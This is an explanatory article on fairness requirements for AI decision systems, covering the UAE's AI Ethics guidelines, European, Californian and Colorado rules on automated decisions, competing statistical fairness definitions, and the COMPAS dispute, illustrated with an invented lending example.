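# Fairness requirements for AI decision systems: representative data, non-operational bias and provable fairness

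## The four requirements and the decisions they govern

Fairness requirements for AI decision systems are rules about how an organisation may treat different people when software helps it to decide who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit. Some are binding law. Others are government advice, and one of the more demanding examples is the UAE government's *AI Ethics* (2022), a set of principles and guidelines for public bodies and companies in the United Arab Emirates. Its first principle, fairness, contains four requirements for the systems themselves, beside a clause on educating staff:

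1. Data "should, where possible, be accurate and representative of the affected population", that is, of the people about whom the system will actually decide.
2. Algorithms "should avoid non-operational bias", the government's term for bias that is not a design feature or is not important to the system's stated purpose.
3. Someone (the clause has no subject) should "mitigate and disclose the biases inherent in datasets": reduce them or their effects, and tell others that they exist.
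4. Significant decisions "should be provably fair".

These requirements are not binding. The UAE government describes the text as part of a self-governing toolkit, leaves every sector free to amend it, and disclaims responsibility for its misuse. The government's later *UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers algorithmic bias only in general terms.

The fourth requirement, that decisions be provably fair, is the strictest and the least settled. The words "provably fair" appear in the statement of the principle and in the opening guideline, but the guideline on significant decisions requires only that they "be fair". The chapter of definitions covers bias, non-operational bias and four kinds of decision, but not fairness or proof. Each organisation is to write down its own definition of fairness for the setting and explain why it chose that one. A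 bank could therefore pick a definition that its system already meets. It would still have to prove this, and the government offers no standard for such a proof.

The softer wording came first, in the Ethical AI Toolkit that Smart Dubai (2019), then the city government's technology office, published in January 2019. It had consulted public bodies such as the health and transport authorities and companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google. Its director general, Aisha bint Butti bin Bishr, said it chose advice over law because the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules". According to *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023), the UAE's AI Office produced the national guide with Dubai's AI Lab and with reference to the Dubai guidelines. Smart Dubai's five fairness guidelines appear in the national guide in the same order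 and almost the same words, including the one under which significant decisions "should be fair". The main change is that data should be accurate as well as representative.

Smart Dubai also supplied developers with an *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*. A developer first classifies its system by the decisions it deals with (non-significant, significant or critical), then grades its own performance on each guideline that applies. Full compliance earns 1 point, partial compliance 0.7 and none 0, and a guideline phrased with "should" weighs more than one phrased with "should consider". Smart Dubai calls a score above 70% decent and a score of 50 to 70% moderate, and warns that even 100% does not make a system fully ethical. The scoring is generous, since a developer who claims only partial compliance with every guideline gets exactly 70%, the top of the moderate band, whatever the weights.

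Smart Dubai did not check the answers. Smart Dubai's *AI self assessment tool has been used on 18 AI use cases* (2020) attributes 15 of the 18 uses to the city's Roads and Transport Authority, which had made the toolkit mandatory for its own AI systems and found ethical gaps it had previously missed. That is a real benefit. A score that developers give themselves is evidence that somebody asked the questions, but it is very weak evidence about how a system treats people.

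### How a decision system works

A decision system is software that scores or sorts people, together with the rule and the staff that turn its output into a decision. At a lender, for example, each applicant supplies inputs such as income, debts and years in their current job. The lender also has records of past borrowers, each with an outcome, "repaid" or "did not repay", which is called the label. In training, a program looks for a formula that reproduces the labels from the inputs. It starts with a rough formula, measures how far the predictions miss, adjusts the formula's numerical weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished formula is the model. Given a new applicant's inputs, it returns a score, such as an estimated 83% chance of repayment.

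The lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold, perhaps 75%, and approving the people above it. Raising the threshold means fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid, so the choice depends on how serious the lender thinks each mistake is. A human may then review the decision. Some reviewers read the file, weigh the score against it and overrule the software when they disagree, while others clear a file every few seconds and almost never overrule it. Unfairness can enter through the old records, the choice of label, the inputs, the threshold or the reviewer, and a proof about the model alone doesn't cover most of these.

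The UAE government defines an AI system broadly, as any product, service, process or way of making decisions whose outcome AI components "materially" influence. One of its examples is a small claims court where software compares a case with earlier ones and recommends a decision to a judge. The whole procedure counts as an AI system even though the judge determines the outcome. A chatbot that follows pre-programmed rules and gives pre-written answers does not count, unless it adjusts how it treats customers based on past cases. By the same reasoning, the guidelines would not cover a lender that scores applicants with a points table written by hand, even if the table produced exactly the same scores as a trained model.

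Now suppose that 10,000 people apply to the lender. They belong to two groups, A and B, that differ in some trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. (Lawyers call such groups protected groups.) The lender approves 6,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay a loan | 6,000 | 1,000 |
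| Approved, and would repay | 5,400 | 900 |
| Approved, and would not repay | 600 | 100 |
| Refused, though they would have repaid | 600 | 100 |
| Refused, and would not have repaid | 1,400 | 900 |

A real lender could not fill in the last two rows, because it does not find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. In this invented example, 700 people who would have repaid get no loan, 600 from group A and 100 from group B. Whether that is fair to group B depends on which figures one compares, and the table alone is not enough to decide which comparison to use.

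### What counts as a significant decision

The UAE guidelines apply only to AI systems that make or inform decisions that are significant individually or at scale. A decision is individually significant if it could significantly affect at least one person's "circumstances, behavior or choices", or has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A set of decisions is significant at scale if the same system or organisation makes them all and together they significantly affect society or groups within it, however small each decision may be. A critical decision is an individually significant decision with a very large impact or especially high stakes.

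Each definition comes with an example. A company's decision to make an employee redundant is individually significant because of how it may affect the employee's finances. That example is clear, but the wording could apply much more widely. A discount offer or a film recommendation can change what somebody chooses. Only the word "significant" excludes them, and the government gives no measure of significance.

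The example of a critical decision is a criminal verdict that carries a life sentence. It qualifies on two grounds, its effect on the defendant's life and the precedent it sets for similar cases. Under the definition, an important precedent can be enough to make the stakes high, so a test case over a modest weekly benefit could be critical even though it involves little money for the claimant.

The hardest example is a website that uses AI to choose what its users see. No single choice affects anyone much, but the government reasons that a popular site's choices may be significant at scale "because any biases in the system will affect a large number of users". This reasoning is looser than the definition it illustrates, which requires a significant impact on society or a group. A bias can affect a million people without making a difference to any of them or to the group as a whole. The government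 also doesn't indicate how popular a site must be. The phrase "the same system or organisation" is useful, however, because it covers separate organisations that use one system. If a hundred small employers all screen applicants with one vendor's model, their decisions form a single set, and an error repeated across all of them counts as one large effect when it might otherwise have been treated as a hundred small ones.

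The precautions the government recommends depend on the class of decision. For significant decisions, people should be able to challenge the outcome, and the operator should run quality checks at least as stringent as those for a human making the same decision. Critical decisions should also have an external audit. This audit guideline does not apply to the website, however many people use it, because only individually significant decisions can be critical.

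The lender's refusals are significant on any reading; the government itself uses an online loan decision to illustrate the right to challenge. Each of the 10,000 decisions qualifies individually, and together they may well qualify at scale. "Provably" fair could therefore mean two things. Proving that the lender treated one applicant fairly means examining that person's file and perhaps asking whether somebody in the same circumstances got the same answer. Proving that all 10,000 decisions were fair as a set requires counting outcomes across groups. Either proof could succeed while the other fails, and the guidelines do not specify which one an organisation must provide.

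### Three legal definitions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, is the oldest of the binding tests compared here. As Simmons & Simmons' *AI and Ethics in the UAE* summarises it, people should not be subject to a decision that rests only on automated processing and is legally binding or significantly affects them. The article's wording is "legal effects" or effects that "similarly" matter to a person significantly, and the UAE's definition uses nearly the same phrase. The UAE government also credits a European Commission page on automated decisions for its loan example. The main difference is that Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, in which no human takes a meaningful part, while the UAE text also covers decisions that AI merely informs. Article 22 has exceptions for contracts that require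 automation, laws that authorise it and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling closed much of the gap left by the word "solely", which seemed to exempt companies that had software produce a score and someone else act on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates people's chance of repaying and passes the figure to lenders. A lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had reached its score. SCHUFA argued that it only helped prepare the decision, which the lender made. The judges reasoned that nobody would then owe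 the applicant an explanation, because the agency would not be the one deciding and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. In European law, therefore, the decision can be made before anyone applies a threshold, and by a different company from the one that refuses the loan.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology define significant decisions by subject, as those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, healthcare, or work and pay. The regulations apply only when the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Covered businesses must give notice before use, and people can in many cases opt out and ask for an explanation. Zweifel-Keegan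 (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives the start date as 1 January 2027 and notes that many systems will escape the regulations because they bind only businesses under the state's privacy law. That law also exempts personal information governed by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what a bank collects from a consumer seeking a loan, so a good deal of lending is probably not affected.

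Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it in 2026 without ever putting it into practice. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April and that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. The most important loss for fairness is that the new act has no affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new act applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

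The replacement act regulates technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Such decisions concern education, employment, housing, finance and lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The influence must be more than trivial and can take the form of ranking, scoring or recommending. Organisations that use the technology must tell people beforehand. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it, and to tell the person how to request a meaningful human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. The attorney general proposed both a lower and a higher threshold for more than trivial influence, and the question remained open through the autumn. The rules were still in draft at the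 public hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wanted the draft's presumption of material influence narrowed to the statutory standard. He also complained that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gave businesses no firm basis for planning. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations urged stronger rules.

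In Europe, California and Colorado, classifying a decision as significant triggers notices, explanations and human review, but no duty to prove that the decision was fair. Ordinary discrimination law may apply whether or not a decision counts as significant under these rules.

The definitions also disagree about which decisions they cover:

| Case | UAE guidelines | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
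|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses a loan | Inside | Inside | Inside, if the privacy law covers the lender and the data | Inside |
| A loan officer weighs the score with other evidence and refuses | Inside | Outside, unless the officer draws strongly on the score | Outside | Inside, if the score's influence is more than trivial |
| Software alone turns down a freelancer for contract work | Inside | Probably inside | Inside, if the privacy law covers the business | Probably outside |
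| A popular website chooses what users see | Inside, as a set | Usually outside | Outside | Outside |

The loan officer's role matters most for the invented lender. Suppose she reads all 10,000 files, honestly considers each score along with everything else, and makes the decisions shown in the table of applicants. Her review takes those decisions out of California's definition and, as long as she does not rely too heavily on the score, out of Article 22, but Colorado's law still covers them. The 700 applicants who would have repaid are denied loans whether or not a law covers the decisions.

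California's list expressly includes independent contracting. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers employment only where it "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", which a freelance contract ordinarily does not. If the same software rejected the freelance designer for the same project, she would have a right to an explanation in Los Angeles but probably not in Denver.

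## What "fair" can mean for a decision system

The UAE guidelines leave each organisation to define fairness for itself, and researchers have proposed many definitions. Some compare how groups fare. Others compare two individuals, or compare a person with a hypothetical version of that person who belongs to another group. The invented lender's 10,000 decisions meet some of these definitions and fail others.

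A little notation makes the definitions exact. G is a person's group, D is the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and Y is the outcome (1 for somebody who would repay, 0 for somebody who would not). P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval among people in group A, and anything to the right of the bar narrows down whom one counts. Four measures cover most of the debate about groups:

| Measure | How to count it | Group A | Group B |
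|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved, out of all applicants | 6,000 of 8,000 = 75% | 1,000 of 2,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate | Approved, out of those who would repay | 5,400 of 6,000 = 90% | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Approved, out of those who would not repay | 600 of 2,000 = 30% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
| Precision | Would repay, out of those approved | 5,400 of 6,000 = 90% | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |

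So the lender can truthfully report that it treats creditworthy people from both groups equally well, even though members of group B get loans much less often. No rule can equalise all four measures when the groups repay at different rates.

### Four ways to compare groups

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, means that

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

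The moral idea is equal shares, which is attractive when nobody has a better claim than anybody else. For example, if a city uses software to choose which residents get a letter about a benefit that all of them can claim, the letters should reach both groups at the same rate. Equal rates are harder to justify for loans. To approve 75% of group B, the lender would have to make 500 more loans to that group, but only 100 of the group's refused applicants would have repaid. Even if the lender could predict exactly who would repay, at least 400 of the new loans would go bad, and many of those borrowers would be worse off than if the lender had refused them.

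Equal shares can also conceal bad faith. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an organisation that selects from each group at equal rates but deliberately picks unqualified members of one group, then cites their failures as a reason to stop choosing people like them. The paper also mentions a milder version, in which firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

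Equal true positive rates protect the people who merit the favourable decision:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

This criterion, equal opportunity, comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It suits cases where wrongly refusing someone is the more worrying mistake, as *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) points out. A scholarship is one example, because a gifted student should have the same chance of getting it whatever her group. But the criterion doesn't limit how many unqualified people are approved. Suppose the lender lent to the same 900 creditworthy people in group B and also to all 1,000 who could not repay. The true positive rate would still be 90% in both groups, even though half of group B would default.

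Adding equal false positive rates rules that out:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

A rule that meets both conditions has equalized odds. The second condition reflects the view that one group should not receive undeserved benefits more often than another. If a tax office mistakenly pays a rebate to 30% of ineligible claimants from one group and 10% from another, the second group can reasonably complain. The same figures are less troubling in the lender's case, because closing the gap could mean making 200 more loans to people in group B who would default, which would probably help no one.

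Equal precision concerns what an approval is worth as evidence:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

The moral case for equal precision is that a positive decision should be equally reliable for every group. If employers learn that a certificate is less reliable for holders from one group, they will discount it for everyone in that group, including the best. But precision doesn't account for the people who never got the certificate. A lender that approved only ten people from group B, nine of whom repaid, would have 90% precision for that group even if it turned away 991 people who would have repaid.

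Some researchers therefore use a stricter form of equal precision, called predictive parity, which also compares the people who were turned down. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it this way. The lender fails this version because its refusals are less reliable for group A, where 30% of the people it refused would have repaid, compared with 10% in group B.

### The four-fifths rule

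US employment regulators have a rule of thumb based on selection rates. The EEOC (1978), the federal agency responsible for job discrimination law, adopted it in guidelines issued with other agencies. Each group's selection rate is compared with the highest group's, and a rate below four-fifths of the highest generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's impact ratio is 50% divided by 75%, or 0.67, well below 0.8. The guidelines cover hiring and promotion, so they don't apply to the lender, but an employer with these figures would have to explain them. To reach 0.8 with the other group's rate still at 75%, the lender would have to select 60% of group B, or 1,200 people instead of 1,000.

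The guidelines allow exceptions to the threshold. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold because this raises false alarms about small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

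A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related. The agencies also look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole hiring process. If that shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the individual steps, so a biased screening program could go unnoticed if later interviews offset it.

The rule is now losing its official support. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the part of the Civil Rights Act that governs employment. The office objected to disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more, whatever the employer intended. OPM, the federal personnel office, then issued a rule removing references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.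 The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review.

None of this repeals the statute. The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, and workers and state agencies can still sue over disparate impact. Employers lose an agreed way of showing that a test with unequal results is justified. The four-fifths ratio will probably remain a convention because it is easy to compute and well known in the field.

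### Calibration

The measures so far judge yes-or-no decisions. Calibration applies to the scores behind them. Among people who receive a given score s, the same share should repay in each group, and that share should match the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s.

Suppose the lender's model gives only four scores and the lender approves everyone above 75%. These figures reproduce the decisions in the earlier table:

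| Estimated chance of repaying | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 500 | 475 |
| 85% | 3,000 | 2,550 | 500 | 425 |
| 55% | 1,000 | 550 | 100 | 55 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 900 | 45 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, so a score of 85% means an 85% probability for every group, and a loan officer doesn't need to know an applicant's group to interpret it. This is the same ideal of equal reliability, and it is valuable wherever people act on a score, as when a doctor reads a patient's estimated risk of a stroke.

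But a score can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. If the lender stopped studying the files of group B and gave all 2,000 people there a score of 50%, the score would still be calibrated, since half of them would repay. But they would all fall below the threshold, and 1,000 creditworthy people would be denied loans because the lender had not tried to tell them apart from the rest.

### Deleting the group field

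The obvious remedy is to withhold the trait from the software, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. The decision, D = f(X), then depends only on X, the rest of the file. The moral idea is that a decision-maker shouldn't look at something that ought not to matter. Orchestras withhold a trait this way when they hold auditions behind a screen, and it works there because the sound of a violin carries very little information about the player's sex.

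A loan file contains much more than the group field. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls unawareness "too permissive" because inputs such as zip codes can track ethnicity closely. As an extreme case, suppose the lender approves everyone who lives in the north of the city, where 75% of group A and 10% of group B live, and suppose that within each group, where people live has nothing to do with whether they repay. The selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are then all 75% for group A and 10% for group B. Precision equals each group's overall repayment rate, 75% for group A and 50% for group B, because the rule selects people without regard to repayment. The rule fails every group criterion, even though the lender never sees the group field.

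A different rule without the group field might pass some of the fairness tests, depending on how the remaining inputs are spread across the groups, but deleting the field doesn't guarantee that a rule will pass any of them. Deleting it also removes the information the lender would need to check whether the rule passes, unless the lender keeps a record of group membership outside the model.

Kusner and colleagues give a case in which leaving race out of a model creates unfairness. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, it overcharges people of that race. If it includes race in a simple linear model, the model can separate the preference for red associated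 with race from the preference associated with aggressive driving, and the overcharge disappears.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

A woman who is refused a loan may care less about percentages than about why a man with the same income, debts and record got one. Dwork and colleagues turned this complaint into a definition of individual fairness, which says that a system should treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the task. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this definition with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency.

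The definition needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. If p(x) is the probability that the system approves person x, then for every pair of people

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how fast the treatment can change as one moves from person to person. If two applicants are 0.02 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most two percentage points. (Where there are more than two possible outcomes, the left side becomes the distance between the two people's full sets of probabilities.)

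An ordinary threshold breaks this condition. Suppose a regulator defines distance as the difference between two people's estimated chances of repaying. The lender approves everybody with 85% and nobody with 55%, so two people only 0.30 apart differ by 1 in their chance of approval. A lottery would comply if each applicant's chance of approval equaled her estimated chance of repaying. On average it would approve 6,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, the same as before, but the number of bad loans would rise from 700 to 975. It seems reasonable to hold a lottery among people just either side of the threshold, but not to lend to one in twenty of the people who will almost certainly default.

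Dwork and colleagues also calculated the largest gap in selection rates between groups that individual fairness allows. It equals the earthmover distance, which is the smallest possible average distance within pairs when members of group A are matched with members of group B. With distances based on the lender's scores, it is 0.25, so the lender's gap of 25 percentage points is the largest the definition allows. If the regulator decided that the scores overstate the difference between the groups, the permitted gap would shrink.

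This definition therefore depends on who defines "similar". Suppose two applicants have equal incomes, but one spent three of the past ten years at home with children. Whether they are alike depends on whether a gap in employment should count, which mathematics cannot settle. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose the distance, or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying its availability was among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the definition for hiring with education and job experience, a sensible choice that still assumes everyone had equal access to both. Another suggestion, which *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses, is to ask a human arbiter which people are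 alike. That may be an improvement, but the result still depends on the arbiter's judgement.

A more recent proposal, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), measures the distance between people only after transforming the data to remove differences between groups that social and legal norms treat as unjust. Two people with different salaries could then count as similar if the difference came from discriminatory pay. This is more open than hiding the correction inside the distance formula, but somebody still has to decide which differences are unjust.

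Even with an agreed distance, individual fairness allows abuse when the groups are far apart. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, as do the same number of people from the majority. Everyone with a low score sees the same loan advert, as individual fairness requires. A hostile lender could make that advert so insulting that nobody who saw it would apply. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, without treating any two similar people differently.

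### The same person in another group

Counterfactual fairness replaces the comparison between two people with a comparison between two versions of one person. Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that individual belonged to a different group. For somebody in group B with file x,

P(D(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = B),

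where D(G←A) is the decision she would have received had her group been A.

Computing this takes three steps, and the result can differ from what one gets by editing only the group field. Suppose that employers pay people in group A $10,000 a year more than people in group B for the same work, and that the lender approves anyone who earns at least $45,000. An applicant from group B earns $40,000, so the lender refuses her. The first step is to infer the background facts that explain her file, such as her skills and experience. The second is to change her group to A while keeping those facts fixed. The third is to work out the effects of that change. Employers would pay her $50,000 and the lender would approve her, so the refusal is unfair on this definition. If only the group field were changed, her income would stay at $40,000, the lender would still refuse her, and the refusal would appear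 fair.

A lender can satisfy the definition by relying only on things that group membership doesn't cause. In many settings this leaves almost nothing to use, so Kusner and colleagues estimate hidden factors instead. They tried this on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades. They believed race and sex had affected every available score, so they couldn't use any of the scores directly. One of their models assumed a hidden quantity, "knowledge", that is independent of race and sex and influences all the scores. Its typical prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for an ordinary model that used everything, including race and sex. A second model, with stronger assumptions, reached 0.918. The loss of accuracy is modest. However, when the researchers tested whether the ordinary models were unfair, they assumed that one of their own causal models was true, so someone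 who rejects the idea of a single hidden "knowledge" would have no reason to accept the result.

The researchers acknowledged that such causal assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with data from experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same observations. This matters for the demand that decisions be provably fair, because any proof of counterfactual fairness rests on causal assumptions that nobody can fully check.

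The imagined world is also hard to specify. If the applicant had been born into group A, she might also have had different parents, grown up on a different street or gone to a different school. Kasirzadeh and Smart's *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that the definition has no meaning until one chooses which of these worlds count and how close each is to the real one. Kusner and colleagues treat an imagined change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. Experimenters test how employers respond to a name by sending them identical job applications under different names, but this leaves out the effects of a whole upbringing.

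Counterfactual fairness correctly rules out the surcharge in the red car example, which unawareness permits. But it seems wrong when there is good reason for a decision to depend on the trait. A hospital that routinely invites women but not men to breast screening would fail the test, though few people would object to the policy.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to equal selection rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies it has equal selection rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal selection rates satisfy it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this, and *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* also treats the two as different. The equivalence seems to depend on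 an assumption that background facts are spread evenly across the groups. Suppose a lender favours older applicants, and its advertising reached older people in group A and younger people in group B. Changing an applicant's group would not change her age or the lender's decision, yet group A would have a higher selection rate. Real applicant pools are often uneven like this, so I would not treat the two criteria as interchangeable.

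### Fair procedure and fair outcome

Ferrara's thesis divides fairness criteria into those about outcomes and those about process. Outcome criteria correspond to the legal idea of disparate impact. Process criteria correspond to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. Equal selection rates and equalized odds concern outcomes, while unawareness is a crude attempt at a fair process. Individual and counterfactual fairness are harder to classify, because both use outcomes for particular people to judge how the system reached them.

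A fair outcome does not guarantee a fair procedure. A lender could give applicants from group B ten extra points if they own a home and take ten points off if they are self-employed, while doing neither to group A. The two effects might cancel out and leave the selection rates equal, but a self-employed tenant in group B would still have lost ten points because of her group. Conversely, a lender acting in good faith can apply the same formula to everyone and still approve far fewer people from a group whose members earn less because of past discrimination.

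To detect the first problem, Ferrara compares explanations instead of decisions. Shapley values, a standard method, measure how much each input raised or lowered an applicant's score. A second program then predicts the applicant's group from these values alone. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

Requiring Shapley values to look the same in both groups can expose effects that cancel out, but it is a very strict test. An applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between her score and the average score. If these values looked the same in both groups, the scores would too, and any single threshold would approve both groups at the same rate. The test is meant to examine the procedure, but it also requires equal approval rates. The invented lender, with approval rates of 75% and 50%, must therefore fail, even if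 all it did was count everyone's income in the same way.

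## Why the fairness criteria conflict

The invented lender has equal true positive rates and equal precision, but its selection rates and false positive rates differ between the groups. Different software wouldn't necessarily fix this, because when one group repays more often than another, it is mathematically impossible for almost any lender to be equal on all four measures. The problem became widely known in 2016, through a dispute about software used in American courts.

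### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores, matched them to later arrests, and treated any score of 5 or more as a higher-risk rating. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

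| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Here a "positive" is a higher-risk rating, so a false positive harms the person who gets it. (In the loan example, a false positive is a loan to somebody who will default.) Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave the higher-risk rating to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

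Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so the rating implied roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that other researchers also said the scores were calibrated. ProPublica answered that the results look very different to the defendants whom the program wrongly classifies. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway. Both probabilities can be calculated from the same table, but they support opposite conclusions about whether the scores are fair.

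### The arithmetic behind the conflict

The criteria conflict because the lender's two groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true. Here it is the share who would repay, which is 75% in group A and 50% in group B.

Take one group of n applicants with base rate p. The lender approves some people who would repay, and their number is the true positive rate × p × n. It also approves some who would not, and their number is the false positive rate × (1 − p) × n. Dividing the bad approvals by the good ones gives (1 − precision) / precision. Putting the two counts into that ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

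false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate.

For the lender this works out as follows:

- Group A: 3 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.30
- Group B: 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.10

Precision and the true positive rate are the same in both lines. Only the first factor differs, and the lender doesn't control it. If the lender keeps the two equal measures equal, its false positive rate for group A has to be three times as high, unless it stops approving defaulters altogether. (A lender that never approved a defaulter would have 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, however many creditworthy people it turned away.)

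The same counts give a second formula, selection rate = p × true positive rate / precision. When precision and the true positive rate are equal across groups, the impact ratio is one base rate divided by the other, which is why the lender's is 0.67. This is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, so a lender that approves creditworthy people from these two groups at the same rate, and whose approvals are equally reliable, must fail the rule.

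In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, that difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 63% higher for black defendants. The actual rate was 91% higher, and the excess arose mostly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended (72%, against 52% for white defendants). The different base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but not one of this size. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at the higher cut-off that some critics preferred to ProPublica's.

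The identity also shows how a flaw in the data affects precision. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. If those rates stay the same, correcting the base rate lowers the overall precision of a higher-risk rating from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction, but the program looks less reliable than either side had supposed.

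### The price of closing one gap

Suppose a regulator orders the lender to raise group B's false positive rate to 30%, to match group A's, while keeping the true positive rate at 90%. The lender must approve 300 people from group B who would default, instead of 100. Its approvals in that group rise to 1,200, and precision falls from 90% to 75%. The selection rate rises to 60%, which raises the impact ratio to 0.80, so the lender now passes the four-fifths rule.

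The lender would have to make strange decisions to hit these figures. With its four scores, it could, for example, refuse a dozen of the people it currently approves in group B and lend to about 212 people whose estimated chance of repaying is 5%.

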